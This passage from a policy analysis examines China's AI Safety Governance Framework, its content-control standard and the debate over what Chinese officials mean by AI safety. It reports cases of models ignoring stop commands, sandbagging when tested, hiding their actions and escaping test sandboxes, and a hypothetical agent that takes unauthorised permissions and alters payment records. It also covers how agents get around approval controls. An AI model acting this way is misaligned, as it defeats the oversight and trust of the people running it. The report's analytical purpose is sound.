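In its fifth principle, version 3.0 singles out agents that behave in uncontrolled ways as a prominent risk. It also calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI to remain under human control at all times. Much of this wording had appeared two months earlier in Xi's Shanghai speech. The preface even says that the framework seeks correct answers to his four questions, just as version 1.0 set out to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative. Some of what looks new in version 3.0 may therefore reflect a duty to echo the leader's latest speech rather than the experts' own judgement.

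### The list of risks in version 3.0

TC260 sorts AI risks by source. Inherent risks (内生安全风险) come from flaws in AI as an information technology. Application risks (应用安全风险) come from misuse and accidents when AI is used as a tool. Derivative risks (衍生安全风险) come from AI's effects on society as a science that imitates and extends human intelligence.

| Category | Group | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models | Hallucination; unreliable safety mechanisms; malicious instructions hidden in inputs; behaviour that departs from expectations |
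| Inherent | Algorithms | Reasoning that people cannot explain; bias; errors in unfamiliar conditions |
| Inherent | Data | False or illegal training material; poisoned data; leaks; poor synthetic data |
| Inherent | Computing facilities | Theft of model weights; backdoors in components; foreign supply cut-offs |
| Application | Agents | Excessive permissions; misread or hijacked goals; compromised tools; corrupted memory |
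| Application | Robots | Misread surroundings; injuries; emotional dependence; chain failures in groups of machines |
| Application | Cybersecurity | Cheaper attacks; defences that fall behind; attacks that agents begin on their own |
| Derivative | Society and humanity | Effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics; escape from human control |

According to OhmyNews, the application category in version 3.0 also covers illegal information that threatens ideological security, "cognitive warfare" (propaganda meant to change how a population thinks), and "information cocoons", in which personalised feeds show people only what they already like. Other entries deal with cultural diversity, unequal access to AI, and the strain AI puts on carbon targets.

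The English terms can make it hard to see how closely officials follow this scheme. On the English contents page of version 3.0, the third category appears as "secondary" risks in one heading and "derivative" risks in another. The day after publication, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun promised to take "inherent and secondary risks" seriously, ETV Bharat reported. He was probably using the names of the first and third categories. The official English version of Xi's July speech has the same pair. The third category includes humanity losing control of AI, though a foreign reader would naturally take "secondary" to mean less important.

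The categories overlap. An AI system that breaks into a computer to finish a task could fall under model behaviour, agents or cybersecurity, and if it could not be stopped, it would also be a derivative risk. The overlap is harmless in a checklist, since a developer who reads the whole list will see the problem several times, but it makes the number of entries a poor measure of official priorities.

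### Hallucination, censorship and chip bans on one list

Hallucination, in which a model presents invented information as fact, is the first risk on the list. Version 3.0 explains that models approximate a complex world from limited data, and that statistical judgements can never be completely reliable. Almost any AI researcher, in China or elsewhere, could have given this explanation.

The AI Safety Governance Framework warns that attackers can bypass a model's safeguards and make it produce "illegal information" (违法信息), and that false or biased training material harms the model's "value alignment" (价值观对齐) and may lead to the same result. Chinese law forbids certain political statements as well as instructions for crimes, so a developer who strengthens a model against such attacks is contributing to both censorship and crime prevention. As early as version 1.0, TC260 listed "ideological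 security" among the things that AI-generated content could threaten. The CAC enforces this part of the list through binding content standards.

Version 3.0 classifies foreign export controls as an inherent risk of AI, in the same category as hallucination. It accuses "individual countries" of using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software, tools and services. It is hard to see how another government's trade policy can be a flaw inherent in AI. The reasoning seems to be that an AI system includes the hardware it runs on, so an unreliable supply of hardware makes the system unreliable.

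OhmyNews calls this the most notable clause in version 3.0, arguing that Americans fear technology escaping from humans, while Chinese officials fear it escaping from the order of state and society and see American technology controls as one cause. The clause supports this account of Chinese officials' fears, but it isn't new. TC260 included an almost identical one in the first version in 2024. That version treated foreign export controls as a danger while also instructing developers who supply AI models abroad to comply with export control requirements, presumably China's own.

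Safety and industrial policy are hard to separate here. In version 1.0, TC260 addressed the supply risk by telling developers to consider the security of their supply of chips, software and computing facilities. A company that took this advice might buy Chinese chips, which would make its service less vulnerable to sanctions and help China's chip industry without changing how the model behaves.

According to SESEC, when TC260 created the derivative category in 2025, it included the replacement of jobs among the risks, together with pressure on energy and resources and threats to education and innovation. The nearest entry in the first version, from 2024, treated work partly as a matter of custom. It was about AI "challenging traditional social order", including traditional views on employment, fertility and education.

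The Framework has included loss of control since version 1.0, in which TC260 listed it last among the ethical risks, immediately after changing views on fertility. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* cites the Framework as recognition that an advanced system might gain resources, copy itself and seek power.

Each of the five threatens at least one of the eleven kinds of security that Xi listed in 2014. Chip bans threaten security in science and technology, illegal speech threatens political security, and unemployment threatens social security, by which he meant public order. The list is consistent by that standard, though its items look unrelated to a reader who expects "AI safety" to mean harm that AI systems cause.

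Combining these risks has a practical drawback because the classification doesn't rank them. A company could truthfully say it had worked on several Framework risks after improving its content filter, replacing its foreign chips and correcting some factual errors, even though none of that work would make it easier to stop an agent.

### What version 2.0 added: a scale for risks

In version 1.0, TC260 had only proposed to classify and grade AI systems. According to SESEC, version 2.0, from 2025, introduced five grades for risks: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Officials and companies are to work out the grade from the setting in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. They can then choose measures to match.

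A translation app with 100 million users, for example, is high on scale and low on the other two factors. An agent that adjusts the valves in a single chemical plant works in a dangerous setting, but at only one site. An extremely capable model that a laboratory has built but not released is high on intelligence and has almost no users.

If one high factor is enough for a high grade, all three systems need strict measures. If officials average the factors, the unreleased model could get a modest grade because nobody uses it yet, even though it could cause enormous harm if it got out of the laboratory or were stolen. A scale designed for products can therefore miss dangers that arise before there is a product, unless it gives separate weight to a model's capability.

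In the first version, TC260 had recommended registering AI systems in particular industries and any system whose computing and reasoning capacity passed a certain threshold, which would cover such a model. Registered systems would need protection throughout their life, from design and research to maintenance. TC260 did not specify the threshold.

The three grading factors include both a model's power and the setting in which it is used, and version 3.0 keeps all three in its principles. They don't support OhmyNews's comparison, in which American policy focuses on how powerful a model is, Korean law on where people use it, and Chinese policy on what it does.

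TC260 also reorganised the guidance in 2025. The first version had separate advice for model developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public. SESEC reports that the second version arranges the advice by the stages in a system's life. This suits AI better because one company often develops, deploys and operates the same system, and a mistake at one stage can cause harm at another.

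### What version 3.0 added

AI products changed between the second and third versions. The preface to version 3.0 says that AI has moved from "answering questions" to "carrying out tasks", with models that plan over longer periods, remember more and use other software. Version 3.0 also adds separate groups for agents and robots to the classification. Wen's explanation is that governments used to deal with real-world conduct that had moved online, while an agent's online actions can now affect the physical world.

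The preface also says that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself, as models learn to optimise themselves and improve recursively, with each improvement helping to produce the next. It warns that the speed and direction of this process might go beyond what people can foresee and control, and calls for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕). The preface doesn't propose a limit on such research or give evidence of how far the process has gone.

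Boxes in the AI Safety Governance Framework describe cases of unwanted autonomous behaviour. Some models kept working after a user told them to stop. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. In some cases a model left its isolated test environment and entered outside systems to improve its score. The framework attributes these cases to industry reports and does not name the models or companies.

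These boxes matter for the rest of the Framework because it relies so heavily on testing. The Framework acknowledges in one of them that such behaviour calls into question whether safety evaluations work at all. If a model hides its abilities from a tester, a grade based on the test is too low, and the measures matched to it are too weak.

In a CCTV report that 央广网 republished, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a layered system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's support centre, which helped to write the document, said in the same report that regular professional tests were still missing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of safety guardrails.

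The framework also warns that users can remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of an open-weight model, and that its developer cannot repair every copy after release. The same entry criticises closed models because a single company designs their safety mechanisms, outsiders can hardly inspect them, and users cannot adjust them.

Both criticisms are fair, but the one about open models is much more serious. A criminal can strip the safeguards from an open model and use it to commit crimes, whereas a hospital that cannot adjust a closed model's rules is only inconvenienced. Listing the two together suits China, whose developers have increasingly promoted open-weight models, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their leading models closed, as Outlook India notes.

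Version 3.0 also adds an emphasis on regulatory sandboxes, in which a company can try out a new product under supervision with some protection from penalties. (It also uses the Chinese word for sandbox, 沙箱, in the engineering sense of an isolated environment for running untrusted software.) OhmyNews describes entry conditions for each sector and rules on when a participant is exempt from liability. A regulator could learn from a sandbox how an agent fails before millions of people use it, and the company could get its product to market sooner. Together these benefits are a joint product in the sense of the earlier model, provided that the regulator stops the trials that go badly.

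Accounts of the three versions disagree about when some of these ideas first appeared. OhmyNews presents the five risk grades as new in 2026, but SESEC had already described them in 2025. Version 3.0 has an appendix on the principles of trustworthy AI, but Wen dates those principles to version 2.0. Of the three appendices, the long one on managing the risks of agents is the most likely to be new.

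### An agent that exceeds its authority

Following one problem through all three versions shows what the revisions change in practice. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to check invoices. The company lets the agent read the accounts but not change them. The agent cannot finish its task with that access, so it obtains more without permission and changes some payment records.

The 2024 classification had no obvious place for this problem. The entry on AI becoming uncontrollable "in the future" mentions systems that acquire outside resources autonomously, but it is about AI seizing control from humans, not altering a few invoices. Another entry covers errors and loss of control in sectors such as finance and energy when they are caused by improper use or an outside attack, but the example involved neither.

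The countermeasures in the first version were correspondingly general. For real-world risks, TC260 recommended limiting a service according to how people use it, removing features that invite abuse, and preventing systems from offering services beyond their preset scope. These steps would help somewhat with the invoices. For the ethical risks, which included AI becoming uncontrollable, the committee proposed only two measures. The first was to filter data and check outputs for discrimination. The second was to equip AI in government, critical infrastructure and similar fields with effective emergency controls, a measure that would not cover an ordinary company's accounts department.

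To prevent AI from helping non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, the 2024 Framework advised developers to keep sensitive data from these fields out of training sets and to trace the final use of AI systems. It offered no equally concrete measures against an AI system acting on its own.

The governance measures in the first version would have placed the invoice agent in a tiered testing system, with registration required if it was powerful enough or worked in a listed industry. The first version also advised developers to follow secure practices throughout design, research, deployment and maintenance to remove as many flaws as possible.

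Version 2.0 mainly improved how risks were sorted, so the company could now grade the risk of its tool. A tool that handles money but serves one firm would presumably fall in the middle of the scale, and the life-cycle guidance would prompt its builders to consider access before and after launch. SESEC does not mention agents among that year's main changes, and Wen links the concern with agents to the leap in their abilities from late 2025.

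The invoice agent fits several entries in version 3.0 almost exactly. Under model risks, TC260 describes models that break rules to complete a task and obtain permissions or outside resources without authorisation. Under agent risks, it describes agents that use tools, perform sensitive operations or reach data beyond their authority because somebody managed their identity or permissions badly. If the agent attacked another system to get what it needed, it would also fit the entry on autonomous cyberattacks, which covers agents that launch attacks in pursuit of a legitimate task.

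In 2024 the framework treated the danger that AI might seek power as a remote ethical possibility. It now also treats it as a defect that engineers can find in present systems. This affects the remedy, because companies can address a defect such as a badly managed password, while they can do little about whether a future AI will seek power.

The appendix on agents contains the remedy. According to OhmyNews, the drafters ask organisations to do four things:

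1. Give each agent its own identity, so that the organisation knows which agent did what.
2. Grant it the least access that it needs for its task.
3. Require a person to approve high-risk operations.
4. When the agent retires, withdraw its credentials and clear away any processes it has left running.

OhmyNews aptly compares this to personnel management, with its appointments, delegated powers, approval procedures and departures. Under these rules, the invoice agent would have needed a person's approval before changing a payment, and the log would record who gave it.

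The company would want these controls for its own sake, because altered payment records would cost it money. The controls closely resemble the permission controls in the earlier example about research budgets. A company has much less reason of its own to pay for protection against a system that hides its abilities from testers.

The controls also have a technical limit. Least access works well when an agent misuses permissions that somebody gave it carelessly, but less well when the agent uses a flaw in the software meant to contain it to gain access that no one granted. Human approval has the same weakness, because an agent can get around the approval step. The framework describes this kind of breakout in its boxes and attributes it to weak isolation, weak monitoring and weak constraints on the model's behaviour. Identity and permission rules address only some of these causes.

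In May 2026, before the third version appeared, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a separate policy that named "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents. Outlook India reports that the policy calls on developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and that it leaves final decisions to users. Officials have also begun to draft a compulsory national standard on agent safety, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, says would be the world's first. Until that standard takes effect, the appendix remains advice, so a company that gave its invoice agent full access to the accounts would be ignoring the Framework but would not, for that reason alone, be breaking the law.

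The third version keeps the life-cycle approach for developers, with separate guidance on research, deployment, operation and use. According to the CCTV report's summary on 央广网, companies should build safety requirements into design, development, launch, operation and retirement. In the invoice case, the developer would decide during design which records the agent may access, test before launch whether it stays within those limits, and check during operation that it still does.

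## The view that safety here mainly means state control

The Framework's controls on agents are only advice, but a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to satisfy the CAC that the chatbot will follow the content rules. Sceptics think this difference shows that officials use *anquan* to mean, above all, the safety of the Communist Party. They warn foreigners not to assume that Chinese officials who talk about AI risk have the same risks in mind.

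### The China Media Project's case

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and the Party's political language, made a clear version of this argument in July 2025. He was answering writers who saw Chinese and Western views on AI safety converging, including Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic.

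Singer had seen the safety pledge that 17 Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024 as a sign of surprising agreement with Western developers about safeguards against catastrophic risks. Colville replied that the signatories already knew what safety tests would involve in China, because the CAC's standards for generative AI had been in preparation since at least February 2024. Ten of the 17 companies had contributed to them. He concluded that "AI safety" in the pledge probably means what it means in the standards, which protect users in some ways but put the regime's political security first.

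Colville also looked at sample test questions that a body involved in drafting the standard had helped write. To pass, a chatbot has to recognise that advocating human rights can threaten state power, that Taiwan's democratisation undermines "national unity", and that academic research or public art can amount to terrorism or extremism.

He then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and described the government's efforts to protect the traditions of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some but also recommended government-sponsored initiatives. One question to three models is only an illustration, and all three companies have since released newer models. The behaviour has continued, though. The advocacy group Human Rights in China reports in its *Digital Rights Report July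 2026* that Kimi K3, a more recent model, avoided questions about Xi, the Party and the events of 4 June 1989.

Part of Colville's argument is that some of what the Chinese state calls safety is "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies", because it helps an authoritarian government shape what people know. *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's (ASPI) The Strategist, makes a similar complaint that Silicon Valley companies leave government abuse out of their definition of safety. On this view, a censorship filter that worked perfectly would make people less safe, so Chinese developers could not answer the objection by building better filters.

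### The Center for a New American Security's case

In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026), a former State Department adviser now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, goes further. He calls Chinese AI governance "an instrument of political control" and says it is not about safety in the Western sense. In his account, the Party wants AI systems that reinforce its authority and stay open to state inspection, and its diplomats hide this from foreigners by leaving "AI safety" undefined.

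Remler writes about threats to American national security, so most of his evidence is about what Chinese models do rather than what officials intend. His strongest evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. CAISI asked models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations and measured how far the answers repeated the Party's talking points. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 1.4% and 3.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.3% in Chinese and 0.9% in English, and an update released four months later scored 25.7% in Chinese and 15.9% in English. CAISI tested copies that did not run on DeepSeek's servers, so the slant is in the model itself, not just in a filter on DeepSeek's app.

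Remler says this alignment with Party ideology deepens with every new model. His figures support that for DeepSeek, but he gives only one score each for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (about 25%) and a Qwen3 model from Alibaba (about 14%), which is too few to show a trend. The DeepSeek increase came before the national standard took effect in November 2025, although the company had helped draft the standard and may have been preparing for it.

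He also argues that Chinese models are insecure. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects the Party probably considers sensitive. The cause is uncertain, but political training may have affected unrelated work. If so, control over speech is making the product less safe in the engineering sense.

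The sceptical publications are not fully independent of one another. *The party's AI* (Robin, Attrill and colleagues, 2025), the ASPI report that The Strategist was presenting, thanks Colville for sharing his expertise in testing models. Remler also uses the China Media Project's work. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent publications would be, and the case depends more on CAISI's measurements and the Chinese rules themselves.

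### The national standard and its 31 risks

The most important rule for this argument is GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which sets basic requirements for generative AI services. TC260 proposed it, and the drafters included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, several leading universities, and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

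An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. The standard sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk, and the last column shows the totals.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Examples | Fewest test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 450 |
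| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy | 140 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 40 |

The first item on the list is incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. The second is endangering national security or harming the national image, and the third is separatism and threats to social stability. The next items are terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, and false information, which regulators in many countries also worry about. The last item in the group covers anything else that is illegal.

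The order of a list is weak evidence of priorities, since something has to come first. The minimum numbers of filter keywords and test questions are better evidence, but they are mixed. Developers need at least 200 keywords for each risk in the first group but only 100 for each kind of discrimination, and the other three groups have no keyword minimum. However, discrimination has the most compulsory test questions. The question minimums add up to 1,130 of the 2,000 or more that developers need, so developers can choose the subjects of hundreds of others.

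The list has no item for help with weapons or cyberattacks, or for loss of control. A developer could include a request for a nerve agent recipe in the tests, since it could count as terrorism, illegal content or a danger to health, but the set of questions could be complete without such a request.

### How a model passes

The tests begin with the training data. Before collecting from a source such as a website, the developer samples it, and rejects it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy" (违法不良). The developer samples the data again after collection, and then has to filter all of it. An assessor later checks the data and the model:

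| Test | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
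| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The last test makes it harder for developers to pass with a model that refuses every question about China. The questions the model should answer must cover China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. Its answers must also avoid the listed risks, so the two tests together probably push developers towards approved answers rather than refusals.

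The pass rates are averages across many risks, so a model can pass while failing completely on one of them. Suppose a model answers every question about terrorism badly and everything else perfectly. If the developer has written the minimum of 50 terrorism questions in a bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25, and the model will pass easily with a score of about 97.5%. The refusal test requires only 20 terrorism questions in a bank of 500, so a sample of 300 will contain about 12. The model will refuse about 96% of the questions it should refuse and pass that test too.

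A model that failed only on subversion would also pass under the same arithmetic, though the CAC would presumably object to it whatever its average. The pass rates therefore do not give political risks extra weight, but they suit a regulator who wants most answers to be acceptable much better than one who needs to prevent even one disastrous answer.

A sceptic can fairly say that the standard's political rules come first, but it also has requirements that have little to do with censorship. Developers must check their models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), audit their software for security flaws, watch for inputs designed to attack the model, and keep the systems that train a model separate from those that run it. Users must be able to stop a company from training on what they type.

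### Filing before launch

The standard gets its force from the CAC's filing system. According to the standard's introduction, it applies mainly to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports the filing, registration, testing and evaluation of those services. Remler describes a central registry of publicly available AI products. To register a product, a developer must provide documentation and pass a broadly defined security assessment. He adds that Chinese rules give the authorities access to training data and model parameters.

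In practice, filing is much more like applying for a licence than sending in a notice. The standard sets out, almost step by step, how to assess each item. Assessors review the company's records, run the tests, compare the results with the expected ones, and mark the item compliant or non-compliant. The developer also needs a procedure for repeating the assessment in-house after an important update.

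Services enter this system based on their influence on the public, not the power of their models. This condition is good evidence for the sceptics. Concern for ordinary users would explain part of the choice, since a flaw in a popular service harms more people, but it would not explain why the condition mentions mobilisation.

### Chen Yixin's six threats

On 13 September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, set out his own view of AI *anquan* in a magazine that the CAC publishes. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports the main threats:

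- **Political security:** hostile forces use generated text, images and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict.
- **Cyberattacks:** AI finds software flaws and produces malware faster, which endangers critical infrastructure.
- **Spying and leaks:** foreign agencies gather data with AI, and Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign AI products.
- **Technological monopoly:** some countries restrict access to advanced technology in the name of national security.
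- **Social governance:** AI develops faster than laws and ethical standards.
- **War:** algorithms increasingly decide how accurately an army can strike.

In a longer extract on the Chinese financial site 金融界, Chen cites two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that cyberattacks are becoming fully automatic. He also warns that outsiders could take remote control of devices through the open-source agent tools that became popular in China in early 2026.

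Chen's first remedy is to uphold the Party's overall leadership, including its control of the internet and data, 聯合新聞網 reports. China Daily's English article leaves this out and starts with coordination between government departments. Chen also asks for stronger security reviews, a supervision platform that gives early warning of risks, faster progress on AI laws, and more research on chips and basic software. The Singaporean newspaper 联合早报 adds that he called for national and regional pools of data.

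None of the six threats in Chen's article is an AI system that escapes human control, though version 3.0 of the Framework, which includes a principle on preventing loss of control, came out the next day. Chen could have written about spies, rumours and foreign hackers because they are his job as intelligence chief. That is at least as likely as the sceptical reading, in which his article revealed the real priorities and the experts only provided respectable language for them. Chen was also not alone in his emphasis, since an essay in People's Daily that June had already called AI a "key variable" for national security.

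The list also includes dangers that Western safety researchers would recognise. An AI system that broke into a power grid would be dangerous under any government, and defences against it would protect ordinary people as well as the Party.

### Whether content rules crowd out other safety work

Even if the sceptics are right about what officials care about most, it would still be unclear whether the officials' rules make catastrophic misuse more or less likely. Working on political content leaves developers less time to prevent misuse of dangerous biology, but the methods they learn might work for both.

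Remler's figures give the crowding-out argument some support. DeepSeek was absorbing more of the Party line while its protection against misuse remained weak. DeepSeek-R1 refused harmful requests about cyberattacks less than half as often as the American models GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5. On a set of harmful biology questions, refusals fell from 98% to 6% between releases of Tencent's Hunyuan models and from 96% to 7% between releases of ByteDance's Doubao models, as the companies moved to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

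Crowding out would produce this pattern, but so would neglect. A company that had never cared about biological misuse would have poor safeguards whether or not it had to censor content. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing similar developers with and without content rules, or the same developers before and after the rules, and neither Remler nor Colville does this.

Remler reports that the refusal rates recovered only after public benchmarks had exposed the collapse. So the developers were able to fix the problem but had lacked a reason to. They seem to work on what somebody measures, and the national standard does not require anyone to measure whether models help with pathogens.

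The earlier budget example can show both effects if we add a filter that blocks instructions for making pathogens. Using invented scores again, the filter is worth 1 to the developer and 6 in risk reduction. At w = 0.2 its value is 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.2, which is well below its cost of 5, so the developer does not build it. If the law has already forced the developer to build a political filter, and reusing that filter's staff, software and test methods cuts the extra cost to 2, the developer builds the pathogen filter. But if the developer has only 5 to spend in total, the political filter uses up the whole budget, and even a developer with w = 1, who values the pathogen filter at 7, cannot afford it.

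The evidence that content rules build useful capacity comes from the text of the standard, which requires developers to keep their question banks up to date, have a reviewer approve every piece of data used for safety training, and test for unnecessary refusals. All of this would help against dangerous misuse. The test for unnecessary refusals would be especially useful, because a filter that blocked every question about viruses would also block legitimate questions from medical students.

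In its note on the translation, CSET doubts that the stricter requirements can be enforced, because competition is fierce and companies release new models quickly.

Some of the capacity would also transfer badly. A government that wants to guide public opinion can tolerate a model that occasionally gives a forbidden answer, because most users will see the approved one, but someone who wants to make a pathogen may need only one good answer. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 65%.

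Open-weight models add another difficulty. Remler says that further training can strip out safeguards at minimal cost, while Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* says that political controls can survive it. It cites a Ugandan chatbot built on Alibaba's Qwen-3 that still repeated Beijing's preferred narratives. Both claims can be true, because a developer who adapts a model to a local language may never try to remove its political slant, whereas a criminal will work hard to remove its safeguards. The fact that political controls survive is therefore not evidence that safeguards against misuse would.

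One of Remler's own observations also counts against his conclusion. He criticises Chinese developers for not mentioning tests for biological risks in their technical papers, but notes that Chinese regulations nominally require such safeguards. If so, the rules are not only about political control, and much of the problem is that nobody enforces the other requirements.

### Arguments that rest on the word

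Some of the sceptical case depends on treating *anquan* as meaning the same thing everywhere. Colville infers what the 2024 pledge meant from the content standard, partly because many of the same companies worked on both. But a company can help write censorship rules to stay in business and also worry about losing control of its models. Its work on the standard shows what it has to do, but is weak evidence of what it meant by the pledge.

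Remler likewise picks out two "safety risks" in the second version of the Framework, challenges to the existing social order and supply chain safety, as signs of political control. They do show that officials use the term broadly. But the Framework has also listed loss of control and help with weapons since 2024, and a reader could cite those to support the opposite conclusion.

The choice between "safety" and "security" in English doesn't settle the question either, because the 31 risks in GB/T 45654-2025 are the same whichever word is used. The standard's official English title uses "security", while CSET mostly uses "safety" because it thinks the drafters were mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems.

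TC260, the committee behind the content standard, evidently uses *anquan* to cover more than forbidden speech. In May 2026 it published a guideline on the ethics and *anquan* of AI applications, which makes human control a minimum requirement and lists a challenge to "human dominance" among the effects of AI (TC260, 2026).

The sceptics can reply that the guideline is voluntary while the content tests are compulsory. This is a good argument, and it does not depend on any translation. It will become weaker if the compulsory standard on agents that officials are now drafting requires companies to show, before releasing an agent, that people can stop it.

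## The view that the policy now covers catastrophic risk

Sceptics see the breadth of *anquan* as a way to pass off censorship as safety. Other analysts think the same breadth allowed Chinese policy to cover catastrophic risk. Xi's doctrine already covered nuclear security, chemical accidents and attacks on computer networks, so an official who wanted to prepare for a runaway AI system could add it to the list of hazards without disputing the doctrine.

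Sheehan and Singer suggest that the Party might accept the addition because an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control. If so, even a government that cared only about staying in power would have a reason to worry about loss of control. Sceptics have plenty of evidence that the Party puts political security first, but that evidence would not count against this kind of worry.

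### What Carnegie and Concordia AI claim

Sheehan and Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, base their case mainly on the second version of the Framework, from September 2025. It has more on weapons of mass destruction than the first version and proposes "circuit breakers" to stop an AI system in an extreme situation. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, told Chinese readers that the update had brought existential risks from AI into policy.

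Their claim is fairly modest. They expect the binding rules to keep putting political content first, and they think Beijing gives development more weight than risk in both words and practice. Colville and Remler would probably accept both points. The dispute is over whether officials are serious about the rest of the list.

Sheehan has since offered a reason why the content rules came first. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a May 2026 interview, he says the Party is handling AI in the same three stages as it handled the internet. Officials first control what the technology lets people say, then use it for growth, and only then govern its wider effects. For AI, he dates the first stage to 2021–2023, links the second to the "AI+" campaign to spread AI through the economy, and thinks the third is just beginning.

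On Sheehan's account, officials would set a strict content standard early on, whatever they think about catastrophic risk. But he bases this account on only one earlier technology, the internet. In its third stage, officials passed data protection laws and acted against monopolies, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. The first AI regulation he places in the third stage deals with human-like chatbots and addiction.

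He also says that AI safety has risen much higher on the agenda, but that leaders "haven't made up their mind" about it. When he asked people involved in the second version of the Framework what its passages on misuse and loss of control meant, they told him they were thinking about the subject but had not yet reached a view.

In CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Tse, the head of Concordia AI, goes further and says that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". The steering committee for Casper and Mindermann's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a report linked to a May 2026 scientific exchange on AI safety, included Tse and four other prominent Chinese experts. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known Western researchers to warn of catastrophe, also sat on it. This gives Tse's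 claim some support, but people choose to join such committees, and the members spoke only for themselves, so their agreement is weak evidence of what most Chinese experts think.

Some Chinese experts disagree with the Americans about whether the danger is real, as well as how to frame it. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* reports that many of them find stories about agents gathering money and computing power unrealistic, because people can always limit an agent's computing quota, credit and permissions, or switch it off. Their view has become harder to defend. CNA reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the test sandbox of Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026. The escape shows that limits on an agent can fail, though not that people would be unable to shut a system down.

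Biological weapons are a better example of a difference in ranking. Sheehan says that China has long been more sceptical than the United States about terrorists making them with AI. He suggests, in what he calls a "half-baked" explanation, that the Party fears the American government far more than foreign terrorist groups. Julian Gewirtz, a former China director at the US National Security Council, rejected this in the same conversation. He thinks the Party plans obsessively for worst cases, and that its lack of concern comes from assumptions about how much AI adds to what an attacker can already do. A convincing demonstration that models help attackers could change Chinese policy quickly if Gewirtz is right, but would have less effect if Sheehan is.

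### How scientists and former officials made the case

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents to trace how concern about catastrophic risk developed in China. A small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about it in the late 2010s. In May 2023, leading Chinese academics and business figures signed a one-sentence international statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, near London, China signed a declaration with the United States, Britain and others that the most capable models could cause "catastrophic" harm. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the same summit, which gave the Chinese scientists something concrete to ask for at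 home.

They were well placed to ask, since Chinese academics often carry policy ideas to officials. Four people stand out:

- **Andrew Yao**, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Xi has praised his work in a public letter. He told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated".
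- **Xue Lan**, also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired the committee that wrote the 2021 ethical norms with their clause on human control.
- **Fu Ying**, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, runs a security studies centre at Tsinghua that has long held talks with American think tanks.
- **Zeng Yi**, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has warned the UN Security Council about extinction and sits on a national committee on AI governance.

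At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute. The plenum decision a month later included a clause on AI safety supervision. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up bodies that they hoped would serve as the institute.

This sequence does not prove that scientists persuaded the Party. Singer and colleagues say only that a speech by Xi suggests the group "may be" influencing him. Some of the people they interviewed presumably took part in the campaign and had reason to think it had worked.

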